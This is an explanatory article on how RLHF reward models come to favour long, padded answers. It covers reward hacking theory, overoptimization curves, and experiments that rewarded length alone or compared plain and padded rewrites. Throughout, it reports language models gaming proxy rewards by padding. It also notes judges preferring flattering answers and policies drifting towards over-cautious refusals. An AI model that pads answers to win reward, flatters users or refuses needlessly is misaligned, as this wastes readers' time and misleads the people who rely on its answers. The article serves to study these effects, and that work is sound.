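# How language models earn reward with padding, and whether checklists prevent it

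## Reward models, reward hacking and padding

Padding is text in a language model's answer that raises the answer's score during training but that the reader doesn't need. Common examples are background nobody asked for, the same point made three times, and a closing line about how thorough the answer has been. Much of it comes from the way developers train chat models. People cannot grade every practice answer, so a second model, called the reward model, does the grading. If its grades favour length, the chat model learns to write longer answers. Partly for this reason, some developers now grade answers against a checklist written for each request instead.

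### From preferences to a score

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a page but is unreliable at answering questions. The standard recipe for turning it into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model, called the policy in this step, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

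A ranking breaks up into preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one the person preferred. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

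The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

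The formula doesn't record why a person preferred an answer. If contractors often chose the longer of two answers because it tended to contain more, a reward model can fit many of those labels by scoring longer answers higher. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues already listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the finished model's faults.

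### Training the policy

The policy learns to raise r, but at a price for changing too much. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the policy now writes. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy moves towards answers that π_ref would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Developers include the KL penalty because the reward model was trained on answers much like the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy as answers move away from those. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, the KL penalty remains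 the most popular restraint of its kind.

Three algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples new answers from the policy throughout training and scores them with the reward model. It makes an answer more likely when the score beats the estimate of a second network, trained alongside the policy.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples new answers but drops the second network. It draws a group of answers to one prompt and rates each as (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
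- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Under PPO or GRPO, the policy can write an answer longer than any in the preference data, receive a high score for it and learn to write even longer ones. DPO trains only on the preference pairs, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and related methods still extrapolated from simple features such as length. The effect was strongest in smaller models.

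### Reward hacking

People had collected examples of reward hacking for years before *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. In one popular example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the course. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

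Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The proxy and the owner's reward are therefore a hackable pair. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy while making the owner worse off. So leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. But Skalse and colleagues also proved that this safety disappears when the set of allowed policies includes every one that chooses its actions at random with some set of probabilities, as language models do. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

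The theorem guarantees only that a bad move exists. It doesn't establish whether training will make that move, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative.

Researchers now use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies it whenever an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, even if the scoring rule is reasonable and the agent exploits a bug in its environment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that maximise a proxy without fulfilling the intent of the task. In this broader sense, reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Cases where quality stays the same matter here because much padding wastes the reader's time without measurably harming the answer's content.

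### The 2022 overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, October 2022) is the classic measurement of whether training actually reaches the bad policies. Collecting enough human judgements to follow true quality closely as a policy trained against a proxy would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

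The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a measures how quickly quality improves at the start, and b measures how quickly the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

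In their PPO runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a higher KL penalty gave no better quality at a given distance. It made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how much reward hacking can occur in a run but does not steer the policy towards better answers.

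Gao and colleagues also worked out what kind of error could make the curve turn down. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, then under ordinary assumptions about the noise, picking answers with higher proxy scores still raises quality, though by less than the scores indicate. Quality falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about kinds of answers its training data did not cover. In their example, the longer answer is better in every training pair, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimisation pushes the policy to lengths where that is no longer true. They report in a footnote that, in other experiments, optimised policies did write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

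An appendix to their paper shows the process on one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30, it was a full sentence about stirring liquids, with a proxy score of 0.65 and a gold score of −0.15. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a still longer sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score was wrong too, at 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The "true quality" in this experiment was also a model's score, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the further gap between such labels and what people actually want.

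These were GPT-3-era models. The 2024 study of DPO-type methods found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted its results, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, so the problem remained even without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to the question of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived a limit on the achievable gain in true reward that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation does not raise the limit. Their measurements closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, which is discouraging because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. They tested selection and reweighting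 of sampled answers, with labels from a model, and left human labels and policy training to future work.

### What counts as padding

Wang and colleagues say the most common form of reward hacking in language models is exploiting writing style, especially length. But long answers are not always padded. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer during preference training. It rose ten places on Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and Lambert thinks the extra length helped those voters.

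In a deletion test, a passage counts as padding if removing it lowers the answer's score but loses nothing for the person who asked. Useless text that doesn't affect the score is ordinary wordiness, which training does not particularly encourage. When an answer makes the same point twice, either copy could be removed but not both, so it makes sense to delete one passage at a time and test again on what remains.

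Padding is harder to identify when only some readers need a sentence. Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and the answer mentions that bleach mixed with an acidic cleaner gives off chlorine gas. Many readers already know this and would lose nothing if the sentence were cut, but others do not, and the prompt does not show which kind of reader sent it. The decision therefore has to account for everyone who might plausibly send that prompt. The warning should stay, because even a small chance of poisoning matters far more than having to read one extra sentence. A line recommending professional advice before any household task should be cut.

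Whether a worked example after a solution is padding depends on the request. If a student asks how to solve quadratics by factoring, and the response rewrites x² − 6x + 5 = 0 as (x − 1)(x − 5) = 0, a second worked equation gives the student something to check the method against. An engineer who wanted only the roots of the first equation, 1 and 5, already has them, so the second equation is padding. Because the text is the same in both cases, a scorer can judge it correctly only by weighing it against what the prompt asked for.

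The deletion test is whether the reader would lose anything, including time, if a passage were cut. A test that counted only lost information would reject every closing summary, because summaries repeat earlier content by design. A three-sentence verdict at the end of a 3,000-word comparison of two leases saves the reader from searching for it, but the same three sentences after a 120-word answer repeat what the reader has just read.

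### Two answers to one question

A small invented example shows how padding gets from the reward into the policy. Suppose a reward model's score happens to equal

reward = quality + 0.4 × (words / 100)

Suppose answer A is a good short answer, and answer B is A plus 300 words of background that the user did not request. B is slightly worse because the useful part is harder to find.

| | Words | Quality | Length bonus | Reward |
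|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Answer B | 400 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

B leads by 0.8, so the reward model gives it a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 of being the preferred answer. On quality alone, the probability would have been σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. The 300 added words count as padding under the deletion test, because deleting them leaves the user no worse off and lowers the score by 0.8. A policy that always writes A and one that always writes B also form the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues call hackable.

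Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so B outscores A every time, even though the probability that B is preferred is only 0.69. Suppose GRPO draws eight answers, six like A and two like B. The mean reward is 3.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so each A gets a rating of −0.58 and each B a rating of +1.73. The update makes answers like B more likely and answers like A less likely, so the next group will probably contain more answers like B. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the ratings would have been the same if B had led by 0.08 instead of 0.8. A slight length bias can therefore affect the update as much as a large one when little else distinguishes the answers in a group.

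The KL penalty limits this. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximises the penalised objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds of B against A therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.8/β). With β = 0.05, the value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports for most of its PPO runs, the factor is e^16, or about 8.9 million. A starting model that wrote one B for every 99 A's would end up writing around 90,000 B's for every A. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, but the shift is still towards B. Raising β to 0.8 would shrink the factor to 2.7. It would shrink the factor just as much for an answer that really was 0.8 better, because the penalty depends on the size of the change in the policy, whether or not the change improves the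 answers.

The policy also has no reason to stop at B. Under this reward, another 100 words raise the score as long as they lower quality by less than 0.4, and B's extra words lowered it by only about 0.13 per hundred. If the policy samples a 500-word answer with a quality of 2.5, that answer scores 4.5 and beats B.

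## An experiment that rewarded nothing but length

The example of answers A and B assumed a reward model that added 0.4 points for every hundred words. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) measured how strongly real reward models favour length, then trained a language model with length as its only reward. The paper found that answers get longer during preference training mainly because of the reward models. Researchers already knew about this growth, but most had dismissed it as an artefact of PPO.

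### Three datasets and one recipe

Every policy and reward model in the main experiments was a version of Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The policies had already learned to imitate example answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three sets of preference pairs, then ran PPO against it for 150 to 200 steps:

- **WebGPT** has 19,600 examples in which people judged long answers to general questions.
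- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of chat replies, all written by a language model. The worse reply comes from a prompt that asks for one, for instance by adding "generate unhelpful outputs", so nobody had to compare the two.

PPO lengthened the average answer on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

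Answers to two WebGPT questions in the paper's appendix give an idea of what the extra tokens contained. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences that covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". Asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed each of the three wrong options. Its answer to this second question is better than the starting model's, but most of the length doesn't contribute to the improvement.

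### How much of the gain came from length

To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO inside each bucket. They called the result the non-length reward gain:

non-length reward gain = sum over buckets of (share of answers in the bucket) × (average reward after PPO − average reward before)

The shares come from both models' answers combined. In an invented example, suppose short answers earn 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, and long answers earn 2.0 before and 2.1 after. If the starting model writes 90% short answers and the trained model writes 90% long ones, the average reward rises from 1.1 to 2.0, a gain of 0.9. The gain within each length bucket is only 0.1, so non-length improvement accounts for 11% of the total and the move to longer answers accounts for the rest.

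On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, and the non-length gain was 0.02, or 2% of that rise. The non-length share was 27% on RLCD (0.25 out of 0.94) and 53% on Stack (0.48 out of 0.89).

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because few answers after PPO were as short as the starting model's, so few length buckets allowed a real comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL penalty tripled, which kept the two models' answer lengths closer together. The non-length share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length the set-up allowed, which left PPO little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

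Buckets also can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A 200-token answer may earn more reward than a 100-token one because it contains more useful information, but this method attributes all of that gain to length.

### Length as the only reward

The next experiment removed content from the reward altogether. Singhal and colleagues threw out the learned reward model and ran PPO with

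reward = 1 − |len/L − 1|

where len is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target: 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. With a target of 156, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, one of 156 earns 1, and one of 234 earns 0.5 again. A correct answer and a nonsensical one of the same length earn the same.

They used AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, to test whether the resulting answers were any better. The annotators chose between the trained model's answer and the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives average length and win rate. Its last row is a check without training, which keeps the longest of eight answers drawn from the starting model.

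| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about two points in either direction, so the first two rows are practically tied. A reward model trained on thousands of human judgements did no better on this measure than a formula that counts tokens.

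The formula's success is surprising. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote just 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons. The longest-of-eight answers were even longer but won only 48%, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty explains this result. The easiest way to fill 156 tokens is to repeat yourself, but the starting model would rarely write such text, so repetition incurs a large penalty. Adding another relevant detail incurs a smaller one, so the penalty may lead the policy to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT, though it hardly moved on Stack. This fits the hypothesis without proving it, since the unpenalised policies also wrote much longer answers. On RLCD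 they averaged 163 tokens, well past the target of 120, and the annotators may have disliked the extra length.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length. If so, both kinds of PPO would look better than they are. The Stack results give some reason to suspect this, because keeping the longest of eight untrained answers won 57% there, nearly as much as PPO with the learned reward. The same method gained little or nothing on the other two datasets, so a bias toward length can't be the whole explanation. Similar judges do have this bias, though. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that correcting for length on AlpacaEval, a related benchmark, raised agreement with the human votes on Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

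According to the same company paper, the length-only result shows that length is "most of what RLHF does in the helpfulness setting" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe InstructGPT used). That seems too strong to me, because more than half of the reward gain on Stack came from something other than length.

The win rates don't settle the question either, because the annotators compared each policy only with the starting model, and on WebGPT one policy's answers were about twice as long as the other's.

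### Where the reward models got it from

Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores fell slightly with length, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer. This suggests that the lengthening comes from the helpfulness reward models.

The reward models favoured length far more than the labels they learned from did. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, compared with 50% for guessing. To test the reward models, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and reward, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because they compared answers to the same prompt, the correlation can't be explained by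 some questions needing longer answers. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

To see how a weak preference for length in the labels became a strong one in the reward model's scores, the researchers tracked preference pairs through five passes over the training data. For each pair, they averaged the model's confidence, r(preferred) − r(rejected), over the last four passes. Most pairs stayed near zero, which means that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. In the minority with a large gap, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it agreed with people's preferences and when it didn't.

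Length was the easiest pattern to find in data where most other patterns were too hard to learn. WebGPT fits this account best. Its reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out labels, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer, and it had the highest length correlation and the smallest non-length gain. Reward models built on the larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate.

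### What happened when they tried to stop it

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO and three to the reward model's training data. The win rates below are against standard PPO, so anything under 50% is a loss. "Failed" means the reward didn't rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
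| Tripled KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Leaving out long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced data | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Random pairs added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
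| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation. The length penalty adds (1 − len/N) × σ to the reward, where len is the answer's length, N is a chosen length and σ is the recent spread of rewards. Leaving out long answers means replacing any answer above a length threshold with another from the same batch, so the policy never learns from the long one.

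None of the four PPO changes brought answers back to their starting length, and all of them ended with a lower reward than standard PPO. The two that acted on length most directly often stopped the policy from learning at all, as one would expect if length was the main thing to learn. The clearest evidence of padding is in the WebGPT column. Reward scaling cut the average answer there from 230 tokens to 128, and annotators still chose the shorter answer 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens made almost no difference to them.

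Changing the data had larger and less predictable effects. Balancing removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT the length correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance, because the reward model had little besides length to learn from. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the labels. Singhal and colleagues don't establish why.

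Stack was the exception. Balancing reduced the correlation from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model kept some real signal. The policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Any annotator bias towards length would have worked against these answers, so this is probably the paper's best evidence that shorter answers can also be better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical answers may have other features that are easy to learn.

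Random pairing adds new examples instead of removing old ones. It takes the rejected answer to a question, labels it as preferred, and pairs it with an answer to a different question. A reward model can't rank such a pair by length and has to check which answer fits the question. With 25% more data of this kind, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Every other change to the data lowered accuracy. But a lower correlation didn't guarantee shorter answers. On RLCD, answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO.

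The last row shows a test of the training-dynamics explanation, which is that a few easy pairs teach the model to favour length. If that is right, dropping those pairs should reduce the bias. Singhal and colleagues kept only about half of the data, the pairs on which the model had been least confident. The correlation fell to 0.31 on Stack but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy fell on all three. So the easy pairs are not the only source of the bias.

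### Newer reward models

Llama-7B is a very weak model by current standards, and its answers here were rarely longer than a few paragraphs. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 repeat parts of the study with newer models, but none trains a policy on length alone.

The correlation between length and reward seems to have shrunk. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation within prompts, as Singhal and colleagues did, for four recent reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. On general prompts, it was between −0.06 and +0.13. The test used 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama 3.2 model. Some of the drop may come from this setup, because an older reward model included for comparison reached only 0.17 on the same answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that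 some newer models even mark down correct answers for being wordy.

The improvement isn't guaranteed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a standard Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores correlated with length at 0.53, although its training data had no explicit preference for longer answers. Something similar happened on RLCD after balancing.

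Answers can also keep growing when the correlation is weak. Three groups trained policies against the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for which Lamparth and colleagues had measured a correlation of 0.13. Answers doubled in length in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026). They grew by about a tenth in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), and by even less in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

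| Study | Policy | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3,792 | 4,207 |
| Weng and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | 6,571 | 7,199 |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 192 | 204 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Weng and colleagues include the reasoning a model writes before its answer in their length counts, which could hide growth in the answer itself. Lamparth and colleagues cut off every training answer at 256 tokens. Li and colleagues' policies wrote no reasoning before their answers and could write longer answers than that limit allowed.

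Most of the added length in Li and colleagues' runs looks like padding. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts with answers graded by a language model, did rise from 77.2 to 90.6 as its answers grew longer. But when the researchers scaled down the reward for longer answers during training, the model scored 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, almost the same length as before training. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

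Simple length penalties still have drawbacks. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) retested Singhal's penalty on three newer models and found that answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the policy drifted towards over-cautious refusals. In Lamparth and colleagues' own GRPO runs, a penalty on every token shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The policy also became slightly more confident in its answers.

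## Plain and padded versions of the same answer

Singhal and colleagues couldn't fully separate a reward model's preference for length from a preference for the extra content that long answers often contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by making pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. They recorded which answer in each pair a reward model scored higher and which one people chose.

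The paper covers five features: length, structure (a list instead of prose), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For length, structure and jargon, the researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Arena. Flattery makes most sense when the user has expressed an opinion, so they generated 100 questions that include an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a broad answer without detail is clearly worse.

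### Rewriting each answer twice

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to add one feature. To test length, the researchers told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But a language model asked to lengthen a text usually changes more than its length. It may also tidy a clumsy phrase, and the reward model may respond to that. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o shorten the long version again, and they compared the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the long one with the original. Any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should then appear in both. The procedure is called RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators.

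One of the paper's sample pairs answers a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short version has ten words and lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version has 41 words and lists the same three benefits, but calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". It also gives jogging and cycling as examples, adds a figure of 30 minutes a day, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

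Most of that is padding, but the 30 minutes a day is a fact that some readers would want. The long version also contains more jargon than the short one, so the two differ in more than length. Picking the long version isn't always a mistake, and the researchers needed human judgements to find out when it was. The paper's appendix repeats the prompt for removing flattery where it should give the prompt for removing lists, so readers can't check how the researchers made the unstructured versions.

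### Skew and miscalibration

The paper uses two measures. With r for the reward model's score,

skew = share of pairs in which r(answer with the feature) > r(answer without it)

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people choose different answers

The ideal skew for a reward model is the same as people's, which need not be 50%. If people prefer the longer version of an answer in 30% of pairs, a good reward model should score the longer version higher in the same 30%.

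Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a reward model and people favor different answers. Suppose that people prefer the padded answer in three pairs out of ten and the reward model scores it higher in six. Skew is 60% regardless of which six they are. If they include the three in which people preferred the padded answer, the model and people disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If they include none of those three, the disagreement covers nine pairs, and miscalibration is 90%.

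Three people judged each pair. For four of the features, the judges were paid crowd workers. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. That result is weaker because they knew what they were testing. The researchers dropped pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 85 to 98 pairs per feature. With so few pairs, a percentage can be off by up to about ten points in either direction.

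### What the reward models and judges preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a 2024 collection of preference pairs from Skywork. The table gives averages over the four.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
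| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | over 50% |

The disagreement figure for length follows from the paper's average over all five features, 39.4%.

The highest number in the table, 89.5% for structure, is the least worrying because people also chose the list about nine times in ten, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about one pair in eight. On short factual questions, a list is often easier to read.

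Length is a clearer case of bias. People chose the longer version in only about a third of pairs, while the reward models chose it in well over half. If people and the reward models had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 53% of pairs. They disagreed on fewer, so the reward models' scores reflected some of what made a longer version better or worse. For jargon, independent choices would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half, so their scores contained no useful information about when technical language helped.

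The researchers also computed the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because it means that people slightly preferred answers with less of these features, while the reward model tended to score answers with more of them higher.

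Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also tested as judges on the same pairs. They were prompted to pick the better answer, with no training on preference pairs for this task. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not choose flattering answers more often than people did, so replacing a reward model with a prompted judge can remove one bias and introduce another.

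### How far people share the preference

People's votes on ordinary answers seem to contradict the 33.7%. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in several sets of preference data. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Voters also favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 had the same preferences, usually stronger, and also favoured emojis and links, which people didn't.

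Both results can be right. Among ordinary answers, longer ones often have more content, and people may be voting for that content. In the rewritten pairs, the longer version adds little content, and most people prefer the shorter one. The reading conditions also differed, since crowd workers had to justify each choice in writing, while Arena voters can vote after a glance.

| Who chose | Data | Words in winning answer | Words in losing answer | Difference |
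|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Arena | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | AlpacaEval | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback | 198 | 175 | 13% |

GPT-4's preference was weakest in UltraFeedback, a dataset where it rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the separate ratings reduced the bias, but the datasets also differed in their questions and answering models, which could also explain the result.

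Zhang and colleagues also tested scorers directly, using 200 pairs of answers per feature that were identical except for the formatting. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 75.8%. Reward models varied widely. One, FsfairX, chose the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs but the version with emojis in only 15%.

Arena's operators have tried to separate style from quality in users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that model rankings changed after a correction for length and Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The correction adds differences in style to the formula that predicts votes, so that a model no longer gets credit for winning with longer answers. A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives a coefficient of 0.238 for answer length and 0.029 for headings. A positive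 coefficient means that the feature helped an answer win when the two models were otherwise equally strong. The correction can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the information that came with it, so it may take away some credit that a model deserved.

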